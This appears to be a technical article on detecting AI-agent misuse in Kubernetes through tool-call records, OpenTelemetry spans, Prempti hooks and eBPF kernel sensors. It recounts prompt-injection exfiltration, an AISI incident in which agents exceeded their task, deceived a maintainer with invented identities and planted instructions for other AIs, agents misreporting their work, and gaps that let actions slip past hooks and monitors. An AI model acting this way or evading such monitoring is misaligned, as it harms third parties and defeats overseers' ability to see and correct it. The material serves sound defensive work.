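# Runtime telemetry for AI agents in Kubernetes: tool calls and process executions as signals of misuse

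## How an AI agent acts in a Kubernetes cluster and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web browser. Companies often run agents in containers on Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes containers across a group of machines, called a cluster, and keeps them running. Runtime telemetry means the records that the agent's software, the operating system and the cluster produce while the agent works. Security teams check these records for signs of agent misuse, which here means harmful or unauthorised action by an agent, whatever the cause.

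*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on checking agents while they run, places the relevant observations in model calls, workflow software, tools, and the boundaries where agents exchange messages with tool servers and with each other. In a cluster, agent activity can also be observed in the Linux kernel and at the Kubernetes API server.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces output; other software has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model decides when to request one. The loop then runs like this:

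1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The application runs the tool. If the tool is a shell, this step starts a new process on the machine.
4. The application sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far.
5. The model requests another tool, in which case steps 3 and 4 repeat, or it gives a final answer and the loop ends.

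The application handles every request in step 3, so it can log each one with its arguments and result. This log entry is the tool-call record, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, offers a common format for it. Step 4 also matters for security because whatever a tool returns, including a web page written by a stranger, becomes part of the model's input on the next pass.

If the developer enables web search, web fetching or code execution, Anthropic runs those tools on its own servers rather than on the customer's machines, and may go through several rounds of calls before the application receives a response. The response lists the calls and their results, but no process starts in the customer's cluster, and the cluster's network records show only a connection to Anthropic.

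### Containers, pods and service accounts

A container is one or more processes to which Linux gives a restricted view of the machine. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, a guide to sharing clusters, stresses that containers share a kernel and are therefore less isolated than virtual machines, each of which has its own. The shared kernel also helps defenders, because a single sensor attached to it can observe the processes of every ordinary container on the machine.

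According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster consists of a control plane, which manages the cluster's overall state, and worker machines called nodes. People and programs interact with the control plane through its API server. They send it an HTTP request to start a workload, read a configuration or fetch a stored password through Kubernetes.

The smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules is the pod, which Kubernetes' *Pods* defines as one or more containers with shared storage and network resources. All the containers in a pod have the same IP address, so a network record that identifies its source only by address can be traced to a pod but not to a container inside it.

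A pod also has an identity, its service account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, a pod gets the default account for its namespace (a named division of the cluster) unless its owner chooses another. The default account has almost no permissions, but administrators can add more through role-based access control (RBAC). One documented reason to do so is to let a pod read Secrets, the objects where Kubernetes stores passwords and keys.

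A program proves this identity by presenting a token. Kubernetes places the token in every container of the pod, at `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`, unless an administrator turns this off. Current versions use short-lived tokens that rotate automatically, and the API server rejects them once the pod no longer exists. But while the pod is running, any program that can read the file can use the token. The API server cannot distinguish an agent from a script the agent has started, because both authenticate as the same account.

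### Three sources of misuse

In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content that it reads. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) staged a case in which a software agent had to download and build a C project. The project's README file led to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent obeyed it by reading `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, and sending it to a collection server. The command looked like a necessary build step. Agents that operate clusters read a lot of content that could carry such instructions. In KubeFM's *Securing AI agents in Kubernetes*, an October 2026 interview, the security consultant Andrew Martin points out that log lines, alerts and even pod names were once inert data but can now change what an agent does.

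An attacker may take over an agent or steal its credentials to gain its access. Ableidinger (2026) notes in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent on a laptop typically inherits everything its user has access to, often including the network, the file system and credentials in memory. In a cluster, the service-account token similarly gives the agent access. Someone who copies the token can send requests from a different program, and those requests do not appear in the agent's tool-call record.

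*An agent exceeding its task to reach a goal.* In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. It was trying to solve the challenge and had not been told to deceive anyone. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the model providers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

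The AISI agents did not break out of their sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes the problem as agents being able to do more than their operators intended to allow. It contrasts this with the intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face the same month, which involved control of a node, stolen credentials and movement between internal clusters. The AISI pattern is in one respect harder to monitor, because an agent that uses only the access it has been given has no requests denied.

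One of the three sources can also lead to another. One of the AISI agents planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read them. If one had, the first agent's overreach would have become a prompt injection for the second.

### A running example

Suppose an agent compiles a weekly sales report. It runs in a pod whose service account can read the Secrets in its namespace, because the report needs a database password. While looking up a formatting question, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions. It follows them and alters a script named `report.py`, then calls its shell tool with the command `python report.py`.

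The script produces the report as usual. It also reads the pod's service-account token and requests all the Secrets in the namespace from the API server. The account has permission, so the API server returns them.

If every source of telemetry were switched on, the last step of this incident would leave the following records.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it would hold | What it would leave open |
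|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The agent's software | Tool: shell. Argument: `python report.py`. Result: whatever the script printed | What the script did besides printing |
| Process execution | A sensor on the node's kernel | A shell and then Python started, with `report.py` as an argument and a chain of parent processes leading back to the agent | Anything Python did without starting another program |
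| File access | A kernel sensor set to record file opens | Python opened the service-account token | Whether the script had a proper reason to do so |
| Connection | A kernel sensor or a network log | The pod connected to the API server over HTTPS | The request inside the encrypted connection |
| Audit entry | The API server | The pod's service account listed the Secrets in its namespace, with the time and the source address | Which process sent the request, and what prompted it |

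The theft adds no process-execution events to those of a legitimate run, because Python can read a file and open a connection without starting another process. Sensors such as Falco and Tetragon, which use eBPF (a Linux facility for running small verified programs inside the kernel), can also record file opens and connections, but only if someone configures them to.

The file and connection rows have a different weakness in that they look normal. The Kubernetes guide to reaching the API server from a pod recommends the official client libraries, which automatically find the server and authenticate with the pod's service-account credentials. Any pod that legitimately uses the API server will therefore tend to read the token and make the same kind of connection.

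The audit entry is the most revealing of the five because this script asked for every Secret, while a sales report needs only one password. But the entry may not exist. Kubernetes' *Auditing* states that the API server logs no events unless an administrator supplies a policy file, which also sets how much each entry contains. At the Metadata level, an entry gives the requesting account, the time, the resource and the type of request, but not the content of the request or the reply.

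The cause of the incident would appear in earlier tool-call records, which would show the agent fetching the poisoned page and editing the script. If the fetch ran on the model provider's servers, those records are the customer's only trace of the page, because nothing in the cluster connected to the site.

### Declared and observed actions

A declared action is one that the agent's own output describes, whether in a plan, the arguments of a tool call or a closing message to the user. An observed action is one that the kernel or the API server recorded while handling it. In the running example, the agent correctly declares that it ran `python report.py` and that the report is ready. The observed actions include a read of the token and a request for every Secret, neither of which appears in anything the agent wrote.

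In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents on their own projects, comparing the agent's closing message in each session with the log of its tool calls. The message referred to about one action in eleven. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the message alone, it recovered roughly a fifth.

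Brevity explains much of this, since few readers want a summary that lists every file the agent opened. But the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its closing message resembled the plan rather than the work it had done. This second result is more worrying for a security team because misuse is often a departure from the stated plan.

The study does not show how often agents make false claims about their work. The researchers tried to measure this with a language model as judge, but the judge accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims where a human reader accepted 36, and they drew no conclusion from the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, counted 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misreported its own actions, such as claiming to have updated a file when it had not. The percentage is a share of complaints, and people post about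 failures more readily than about successes, so it is not an error rate for agents.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the tool-call log as the independent record because the software around the model writes it, rather than the model. That is reasonable for checking a summary. For detecting misuse, the log is good evidence that a request occurred but weak evidence of what followed. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which presents a kernel-level tracing tool, points out that one high-level instruction can set off operating-system operations that never appear in the application's own record. *AgentKernel* (2026), which presents a design for an agent operating system, adds that a malicious tool can pass a check of its parameters and still start child processes or reach resources outside its declared scope. A shell command is the clearest example, because its argument can name a program whose contents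 the log does not include.

Observed actions, by contrast, do not reveal their purpose. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system-level monitor cannot distinguish an agent saving a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent saving malware. Permissions do not resolve this ambiguity either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent can call an interface from whether a particular call is authorised for this task on behalf of this user, and finds that the large cloud providers' access controls check only the first. In the running example, RBAC allowed the request, so an auditor who had only the audit entry would see a permitted account performing a permitted action.

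So a defender needs both kinds of record and a way to connect them. *AgentLoupe* (2026), another kernel-level tracing tool, is based on the premise that security auditing requires tracing each system action back to the model interaction that caused it.

### Why agents strain ordinary monitoring

Monitoring of ordinary containers relies heavily on repeated behavior. A web server's container runs the same program every day, so a shell starting inside it is a good reason to raise an alert. An agent's container may also run the same program every day, but what that program does depends on the prompt. Asked to find and fix a bug in an authentication module, an agent might open dozens of files, start a compiler and run tests in Python, as Zheng and colleagues illustrate. Given a different prompt, the agent might download scripts in the same container. A filter that watches only for `git` commands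 misses an agent that gets the same result with `curl` and `bash`.

Commands that look dangerous also occur in normal work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, of which 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletions and forced overwrites of shared code. That averages about one match for every five sessions. On a large development team, a rule that flagged every match would produce many alerts, most of them probably for work that somebody had asked for.

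An agent can produce many events in a single short task. The staged attack in *AgentSight* produced 521, which the tool merged into 37 before a second language model judged them. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes other ways agents break the usual assumptions about a cluster, including dependencies that change while the agent runs and credentials that give access to several separate systems.

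Conventional monitoring is still useful because some actions are odd whatever the prompt was. The narrower an agent's job, the more actions fall into this group. An agent that writes sales reports, for example, has no reason to list every Secret. AISI discovered its incident because general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team shut down all the runs within an hour of that alert. By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for three days, since 25 July, and nothing had been monitoring the agents' actions as they happened.

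## Tool-call records: what agents, tool servers and hooks report

A tool call passes through several programs between the model's request and the tool's reply, and a defender can record it at each of them. The application that runs the agent can log the call from its own process. It can also start a hook, a separate program that checks the call before the tool runs. Many agents reach tools on other servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding and calling tools, and those servers can log the requests they receive. A company can also place a gateway, a proxy that forwards and logs traffic, between its agents and the models and servers they use.

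### Callbacks inside the agent's process

Agent frameworks often let a developer register a callback, a function that the framework runs each time the agent uses a tool. HexDocs' *Tool Callbacks*, the documentation of a library for running Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a typical record, which contains the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the input, the result, an error flag and the time. Because the record includes the result, the callback must run after the tool has finished, so it can report a harmful call but not prevent it.

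Some agents have built-in logging. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code can export metrics, log events and traces once someone enables them through environment variables. Niemi, writing for the security company Elastic, lists five types of log event: model requests, model errors, user prompts, tool results and tool decisions. A tool-decision event records whether a person or the agent's settings approved the call, which a kernel sensor could not capture. Every event includes the user's email address and identifiers for the session and prompt, so an investigator can trace a command back to the message that led to it.

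The default settings omit most of what an investigator would want. Elastic's *Claude Code* documents separate switches for recording prompt text, tool inputs and tool results, all off by default. If telemetry is enabled but these switches are left unchanged, the record of a shell command includes the tool's name, the call's duration and whether it succeeded, but not the command itself.

Coverage also varies between products. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* reports that, as of May 2026, VS Code Copilot exported traces, metrics and events, OpenAI's Codex exported log events and metrics, and Claude Code's traces were still in beta. In in-house agents, application code often runs tools directly, and automatic logging may not cover those calls. If so, developers have to write code to record them.

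### Hooks, tool servers and gateways

A hook is a command that the agent's application runs at a fixed point, such as just before each tool call. The application passes the call's details to the hook and waits for a response, so the hook can block the call as well as record it. The hook can store the record where the agent can't access it. A record made before execution contains the call's arguments but not its result. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules*, the field list for a commercial product, includes events from hooks that run before and after a tool call.

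An MCP server can log every call it receives, whichever program sent it. Suppose the sales-report agent queried its database through an MCP server elsewhere in the cluster. The server could log each query and its result, and a hijacked agent could not edit that log from its own pod. The log would also include queries from an attacker who had copied the agent's credentials, which the agent's own log would miss. But the server does not receive the user's prompt or the agent's calls to other tools, so its log would not include the command `python report.py`.

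Some MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it through a pipe, so a network gateway receives none of this traffic. The agent's application usually starts such a server as a child process with the same user's permissions, so the server's log is hardly more independent than a callback's.

Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, describes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* what a gateway can record. For model traffic, this includes the model requested, the model that answered, the latency, the token count and the outcome. The gateway can also log the MCP calls that a company routes through it. Wang acknowledges that it does not record planning and tool use inside the application, or calls that bypass it.

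A gateway for model traffic can still record local tool calls, because the calls and their results travel in the messages to and from the model. If the gateway stores those messages, it will have both `python report.py` and whatever the script printed, even though the shell ran inside the pod. The messages show what the model requested and what the application reported back, but they don't prove that the application ran the command as requested. TrueFoundry offers a setting that strips inputs and outputs from the records it exports, so a security team that receives only the stripped records can't see the tool calls or the rest of the conversation.

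### A tool call in OpenTelemetry's format

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, agreed names for the fields in telemetry, so that one vendor's software can interpret another's records. Its basic unit is the span: one timed operation with named attributes and a link to its parent operation. The spans from one piece of work form a tree called a trace. Under the conventions for generative AI, the running example from the previous section would produce a trace like this:

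```
invoke_agent sales-report
├── chat example-model
├── execute_tool web_fetch
├── chat example-model
├── execute_tool edit_file
├── chat example-model
├── execute_tool shell
└── chat example-model
```

The top span covers the whole run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives it the agent's name, identifier and version, and a conversation identifier, where these are available. Each `chat` span is one request to the model, and each `execute_tool` span is one use of a tool. The tree shows the order of events but not their causes. The fetched page led to the edit, but the two spans are siblings, as they would be if the events were unrelated.

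OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the tool span. The table shows this span's values for the last tool call in the example, with every optional field enabled.

| Attribute | Requirement level | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `shell` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended if available | `call_103` |
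| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Recommended if available | `function` |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended if available | `Run a shell command` |
| `error.type` | Required if the call failed | absent |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-In | `{"command": "python report.py"}` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-In | `Weekly report saved.` |

Software that follows the conventions includes recommended attributes by default and adds opt-in attributes only if a user configures it to. Without that configuration, the span records that a shell tool ran and reported no error.

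Even the full version of the span looks harmless. It contains the command that the agent runs every week, an accurate result and, correctly, no error. A legitimate run would produce the same span except for its identifier and times, so no rule that reads only this span could distinguish the theft of the Secrets from an ordinary report.

The evidence is in the two earlier tool spans. The result of `web_fetch` contains the page with the hidden instructions, and the arguments of `edit_file` contain the code that the agent added to `report.py`. Both fields are opt-in, so a team that accepts the defaults would know only that the agent fetched a page, edited a file and ran a shell, as agents also do in many legitimate tasks.

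The standard attributes of an `execute_tool` span include neither the agent's name nor the conversation identifier. A rule that permits shell commands for one agent and forbids them for another therefore requires looking up the parent span, unless developers copy those fields onto each tool span. The standard attributes also do not identify the process that the tool started, so the span alone is not enough to find the matching kernel event.

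### Privacy and sampling

OpenTelemetry has good reasons for leaving content out. Its specification warns that tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information, and says software should not record the model's instructions, inputs and outputs unless a user opts in. If a tool reads a database password and returns it to the agent, a log of results will contain the password. A security team that records everything creates a new store of secrets, which may be accessible to every engineer who uses traces to investigate slow requests.

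OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the messages exchanged with the model. Software can leave out their content, put it on the spans, or store it separately and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, since that storage can have its own access controls. The choice also affects tool calls, because the message history sent to the model includes earlier calls and their results. Separate storage suits security work well because detection software and a few investigators can read the content while other engineers see only the timings.

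Sysdig takes a middle course by extracting the shell command, file path and MCP server name into separate fields and removing free text from the rest of the tool's input. What remains is enough for most rules. But if file contents count as free text, the code that the agent wrote into `report.py` would be removed, and in this case that code is the clearest evidence of what went wrong.

Sampling, which means keeping only a portion of traces to save money, can also lose evidence of misuse. A random tenth of traces is enough to study performance because slow requests tend to recur, but misuse may happen only once. Sampling at that rate has a nine-in-ten chance of discarding the only run in which the agent followed the hidden instructions.

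Smarter sampling helps, but OpenTelemetry's conventions provide little information to base it on. They list the attributes that software should supply at the start of a span so that a sampler can use them, and for `execute_tool` the only one listed is the operation name. The span's name normally identifies the tool, but a sampler cannot count on having the arguments. Many systems also decide whether to keep a whole trace when its first span starts, before the agent has chosen any tool.

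A team can instead wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it, and then keep every trace in which an agent ran a shell or edited a file. The OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives and forwards telemetry, has a component for this called tail sampling. A team can also send tool calls as log events, which trace sampling does not normally discard. Under the specification, software that supports uploading content to separate storage should do so whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so the content of a conversation can remain available after its trace is discarded.

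### The MCP conventions

Version 1.39 of the semantic conventions added a format for MCP. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that before then, an agent and the MCP server produced separate traces, and nothing connected them.

Under the conventions, a call to a tool named `query-orders` produces two spans named `tools/call query-orders`, one on the agent's side and one on the server's. Their attributes can include the MCP method, session, protocol version, tool name and request number. To join the spans, the agent's software sends a trace identifier with the call. A Go package for this purpose, documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), puts the identifier in the `_meta` field of the request's parameters. The server reads it and records its span as a child of the agent's.

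Joined spans let a defender compare different programs' records of the same call. If the server logs a call that has no counterpart in the agent's trace, somebody may be using the agent's credentials from elsewhere. Sampling or a client that does not send identifiers can also cause the mismatch, so a missing counterpart is better treated as a reason to investigate than as an alarm. The server must also support the conventions. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, changed its span names and session field to match them, but a server without such support may record nothing in this format.

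When the agent's framework already records a tool span, the MCP software should add its attributes to that span instead of creating a duplicate. The same kind of call may therefore appear as `execute_tool query-orders` in one system and `tools/call query-orders` in another, and a rule that matches on one span name will miss the other. Matching on the operation name finds both in Greptime's example, because the MCP client span there also has `execute_tool` as its operation name.

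### An unfinished standard

OpenTelemetry still labels all these conventions as in development, so names and structures can change. In June 2026, with version 1.42.0, the project moved the generative-AI and MCP definitions from its main collection to a separate repository. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), the move was meant to let the working group publish changes without waiting for the main release cycle. The old pages now direct readers to the new location. Wang found no official release in the new repository on 21 August. Datadog's monthly summaries from July to October do not mention one either, although they are only a few lines long.

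The practical danger for detection is a rule that depends on a field nobody sends. Version 1.37 of the standard renamed the attribute for the model provider and changed how software records conversations. Existing software should keep the old format until a user opts in to the new one, so both are in use. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, lists "silent failures" among the reasons to care about the standard, and describes teams that believed they were sending data in the 1.37 format but were sending older or non-standard fields. Someone will probably notice the empty chart if a dashboard has the wrong field name, but a detection rule with the wrong field name raises no alerts, so it looks the same as a working rule when nothing is wrong.

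Field names also differ between formats. OpenInference, a rival set of conventions, uses names beginning with `llm.` where OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.`. Dynatrace describes a component that translates such fields, and reports that the company behind OpenInference donated it to OpenTelemetry in June 2026. Until the formats converge, the safest check is to have each agent make a harmless test call and confirm that the rule fires. Repeating the test after every upgrade would catch renamed fields.

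### Prempti: checking a call before it runs

Traces describe calls after the fact. In May 2026 the developers of the Falco sensor introduced Prempti, an experimental tool that applies Falco's rules to an agent's tool calls before they run. Grasso, in *Introducing Prempti*, gives the sequence:

1. Claude Code is about to use a tool and first runs Prempti's hook.
2. The hook starts a small program, the interceptor, which sends the details of the call to Falco over a local connection.
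3. A Falco plugin turns the details into an event from a source called `coding_agent`.
4. Falco's rule engine compares the event with the rules.
5. The interceptor returns the verdict to Claude Code, which runs the tool, blocks it or asks the user.

If several rules match, deny takes priority over ask, and ask over allow. A call that matches no rule goes ahead. After a denial, the agent receives an explanation written for a language model, so it can tell the user what happened and try something else. In Grasso's demonstration, an agent tried to read from and write to protected locations in the user's home directory, and Prempti blocked both attempts.

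By default, Prempti runs in guardrails mode and enforces its verdicts. In monitor mode, it evaluates the same rules and logs the verdicts but lets every call proceed. Grasso recommends starting in monitor mode for a few sessions to learn what the agent normally accesses.

The `coding_agent` source provides a fixed set of fields for rules to use. The most useful ones are below, with the values they would have if the sales-report agent were built on Claude Code, whose shell tool is called Bash.

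| Field | Content | Value for the last call |
|---|---|---|
| `agent.session_id` | The agent's session | `session-12` |
| `agent.real_cwd` | Working directory, with links resolved | `/work/reports` |
| `agent.permission_mode` | How much approval the session requires | `default` |
| `tool.name` | The tool | `Bash` |
| `tool.use_id` | Identifier of this call | `call_103` |
| `tool.input` | The complete input | `{"command": "python report.py"}` |
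| `tool.input_command` | The shell command, for Bash only | `python report.py` |
| `tool.real_file_path` | The target file, for Read, Write and Edit only | empty |

There is no field for the result because the tool has not run yet. The user's prompt is also missing, but another field gives the location of the session's transcript.

Grasso's example of a rule blocks commands that feed text straight into a shell. Such a command can download a script from a website and run it in one step, before anyone has a chance to read it. Line by line, the rule works as follows:

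- `rule: Deny pipe to shell` gives the rule its name, which also appears in the message to the agent.
- `desc` explains the rule to human readers.
- `condition` opens with `tool.name = "Bash"`, which limits the rule to shell commands.
- The condition goes on to require that `tool.input_command` contain `| sh`, `| bash` or `| zsh`. The vertical bar passes one program's output to the next, and the three names are common shells.
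- `output` is the explanation that the agent receives. The placeholder `%tool.input_command` inserts the blocked command.
- `priority: CRITICAL` sets the severity in the log.
- `source: coding_agent` applies the rule to tool calls. Without this line, Falco would apply it to system calls.
- `tags: [coding_agent_deny]` makes the verdict a denial. A different tag would ask the user, and an empty list would only log the call.

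The rule is easy to review, but it matches text regardless of what the command does. It would block a command ending in `| sha256sum`, which computes a checksum, because it contains `| sh`. Falco's guide to writing rules describes the same problem: a condition that looks for `rm`, the command to delete files, also matches `arm64`, a type of processor. The rule also does not cover a script that the agent saves to a file and then runs, as developers routinely do and as the agent in the running example did.

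Prempti would therefore allow `python report.py`. It would probably allow the edit too, because the default rules on file access concern sensitive paths and files outside the working directory, and `report.py` is neither. Since `tool.input` holds the complete input, a team could write a custom rule that denies any edit that adds the path of the service-account token to a script. This rule would stop the theft if the added code named the path, but not if the code used an official Kubernetes client library, which finds the token automatically.

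### What the hook cannot observe

Prempti's main limit, which Grasso acknowledges, is that it receives the tool call the agent declares, not the system calls that follow. If an agent writes a C program, compiles it and runs it, the rules can examine `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`, but not what `./main` does. Grasso recommends Falco's kernel sensor for that. Prempti's own copy of Falco runs without a kernel driver, so it receives nothing from the kernel.

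Falco's *Prempti*, the project's main documentation page, describes coverage as strongest for reading, writing and editing files, where the agent specifies the exact file. Coverage is weaker for Bash, where a rule can check only the command's text, before the shell interprets it. For MCP tools, a rule can check the request but not what the server then does. The page describes Prempti as "cooperative" and states that it will not contain a determined adversarial agent. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026), a version of the announcement from the foundation that hosts Falco, notes that the tool needs neither root access nor kernel modules. This makes Prempti easy to install but limits it to the privileges of the user who runs the agent.

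Prempti's default rules are meant to protect it from the agent it monitors. They block the agent from running Prempti's control program, even to check its status, and from editing files in its installation directory. The Falco project explains that the agent is the threat the rules defend against, so it should not write and load its own policy. A person has to install each new rule by stopping the service, copying the file and starting the service again. Tool calls are not monitored while the service is stopped, so it makes sense to pause the agent first.

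Prempti's installers are also for personal computers rather than Kubernetes clusters, and its documentation lists Claude Code as the only agent supported so far. When a rule requires approval, an unattended agent in a pod has nobody to give it, so a team adapting the design for a cluster would have to choose between denial and logging for each rule, or send the approval requests to someone on call.

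### How far to trust a tool-call record

Tool-call records are valuable mainly because they contain the reason for an action, which the API server's audit entry in the running example cannot. They also cover tools that run on a model provider's servers, and they identify the session and sometimes the person behind it. A hook can block a call before it does harm, while an audit entry only describes a request the server has already handled.

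Tool-call records can be unreliable because they depend on the program being observed. An agent with a shell may be able to change the settings of the software that writes the log, and an attacker who controls the process can turn off a callback or feed it false data. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face involved falsified agent transcripts. Most failures will be simple oversights, such as when someone forgets to turn on argument recording or a developer adds a tool without adding a record for it.

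The reliability of an agent's own tool-call records depends on who controls the agent. In a simple prompt injection, the model follows bad instructions but the surrounding software works as designed, so the callbacks and hooks still report accurately. They also report accurately when an agent oversteps its task without changing its own configuration. If someone has taken over the process or stolen its credentials, these records can no longer be relied on, and the useful ones are those kept elsewhere. An MCP server or gateway outside the pod keeps its own log even if the agent's process produces false records, provided the traffic passes through that server or gateway.

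Defenders can also watch for tampering that weakens the agent's own records. Sysdig lists fields for changes to a coding agent's configuration, including newly added hooks, MCP servers and permissions. An alert on these changes would detect one kind of tampering. The product also attaches a session identifier to both hook events and system-call events, so an analyst can compare them.

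## Process-execution events: how kernel sensors capture them

A tool-call record contains what the agent asked for. To learn what the resulting command did, a defender needs records from the Linux kernel, which handles every system call. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, such as to open a file, make a connection or start another program. A process starts a program with the `execve` system call, and a process-execution event records that call.

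InfoQ's *Kernel-Level Ground Truth* gives the main security argument for collecting these events in the kernel. An attacker with root access in a container can kill a logging program that runs beside the application, but would have to escape to the host to tamper with a kernel sensor. The argument applies only to containers that run without host privileges.

### From the shell tool to `execve`

When the sales-report agent calls its shell tool with `python report.py`, Linux starts the shell in two steps:

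1. The agent's process calls `clone` (or the older `fork`), which creates a new process with its own process ID. The new process is still running the agent's program.
2. The new process calls `execve` with the path of the shell and its arguments. The kernel loads the shell in place of the agent's program, and the process ID stays the same.

The shell must then start Python. It can repeat both steps, but a shell with only one command to run often skips `clone` and replaces itself with that command. In the Tetragon sensor's documentation, *Concepts* gives an example in which Bash received a command to run `curl`. Both programs have the process ID 52699, and they started about 3.4 milliseconds apart. A sensor that watched only for new processes would not have recorded `curl`.

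### Where a sensor attaches

While the kernel handles an `execve`, a sensor can run its own code at several points called kernel hooks. These are unrelated to the hooks in an agent's software. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares four types of eBPF program by the hooks they use.

| Program type | Where it attaches | What it can observe | Main weakness |
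|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Fixed markers in the kernel's code, including the entry and exit of system calls | The arguments on entry, the result on exit | Arguments can change after the sensor reads them |
| Kprobe | The start or end of almost any kernel function | The function's arguments and return value | Functions change between kernel versions |
| Tracing (fentry/fexit) | Mostly the same functions, through a faster jump | The same | The same, and it needs Linux 5.5 |
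| Security module (LSM) | The points where Linux decides whether to allow an operation | The operation, with the option to refuse it | No view of individual system calls; needs Linux 5.7 |

Hiramatsu's *Kprobe-based Event Tracing*, part of the kernel documentation, notes that an administrator can add and remove kprobes while the system is running. Kprobes are convenient for investigating something new, but a sensor that relies on them needs retesting after a kernel upgrade.

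The weakness in the tracepoint row comes from how system calls pass text. To run a program, a process gives the kernel the address in its own memory where the program's path is stored. A sensor at the entry point reads the text at that address, and the kernel reads it again a moment later. If the text changes between the two reads, the event contains the wrong path. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 (69%) take at least one such address, as do 30 of the 41 that Falco's attack signatures use.

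Hooks that run later avoid the problem, because by then the kernel is working from its own copy. These include LSM programs and some tracepoints outside the system-call interface. Aqua Security's *sched_process_exec* documents one such tracepoint, which the Tracee sensor uses. The tracepoint fires when the kernel's scheduler handles the execution, and the event includes the program's path, interpreter, arguments and environment variables.

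Timing also determines whether an event describes an attempt or an outcome. A program that searches several directories for `python` may call `execve` for each one and succeed only once. A sensor attached at the entry to `execve` records every attempt, but it needs a second attachment at the exit to record which one succeeded. Failed attempts are worth keeping for security because a refused operation may be the only trace of something an agent tried to do.

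### The eBPF program and its verifier

The kernel runs the sensor's eBPF program at the hook. A bug in ordinary kernel code can crash the machine, so Linux runs every eBPF program through a verifier before loading it. According to InfoQ, the verifier follows each path the program could take and checks that the program ends, stays within its permitted memory and uses no more than 512 bytes of stack, a small working area. It rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some safe programs that are too complicated for it to check.

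These limits keep the kernel part of a sensor simple. It typically just copies a few identifiers and arguments into a record. Falco's developers caution against moving all filtering into the kernel because the application has to wait while this code runs. They add that the code has only the raw arguments of a system call and can't easily relate them to other events.

Tetragon does more of the filtering in the kernel. Its users write tracing policies that specify a hook, the arguments to read and the conditions for reporting a match. An operation that doesn't match produces no record for the rest of the sensor to process, which avoids most of the overhead for frequent operations such as reads and writes.

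eBPF programs can also attach to functions in ordinary applications, and AgentSight uses this ability to read an agent's traffic with its model before encryption.

### From a kernel record to a named pod

The eBPF program writes its record into a memory buffer that it shares with the sensor's main program. By default, Falco gives each processor core its own fixed-size buffer, but its current eBPF driver can also use fewer, larger buffers that several cores share. Falco's libscap library takes events from the driver, and its libsinsp library adds context and analyses them (Douglas, 2025).

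Most of that context is missing from the original record because Linux doesn't track pods. It does group processes into cgroups to control their resource use, and common container software gives each container its own cgroup. The sensor can use the cgroup or a similar identifier to find the container, then look up the container's name, pod and namespace through the container software and the Kubernetes API server. Sensors cache the results to avoid repeating the lookup for every event.

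According to Elastic, a process event contains the Linux user ID inside the container, such as 0 for root, while the Kubernetes audit log contains the service account, so the user in a process event is easy to misread. The sensor also cannot identify an administrator who opens a shell in a pod with `kubectl exec`, because information about the control plane is not available in the kernel, according to Falco's documentation. The audit log is needed to identify both the service account and the administrator.

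### The events in the running example

The table shows the main fields of a Tetragon event for each of the two programs that the shell tool starts. The letters stand for identifiers that are much longer in practice.

| Field | Meaning | Shell event | Python event |
|---|---|---|---|
| `binary` | Program path | `/bin/bash` | `/usr/bin/python` |
| `arguments` | Arguments | `-c "python report.py"` | `report.py` |
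| `pid` | Process ID | 4187 | 4187 |
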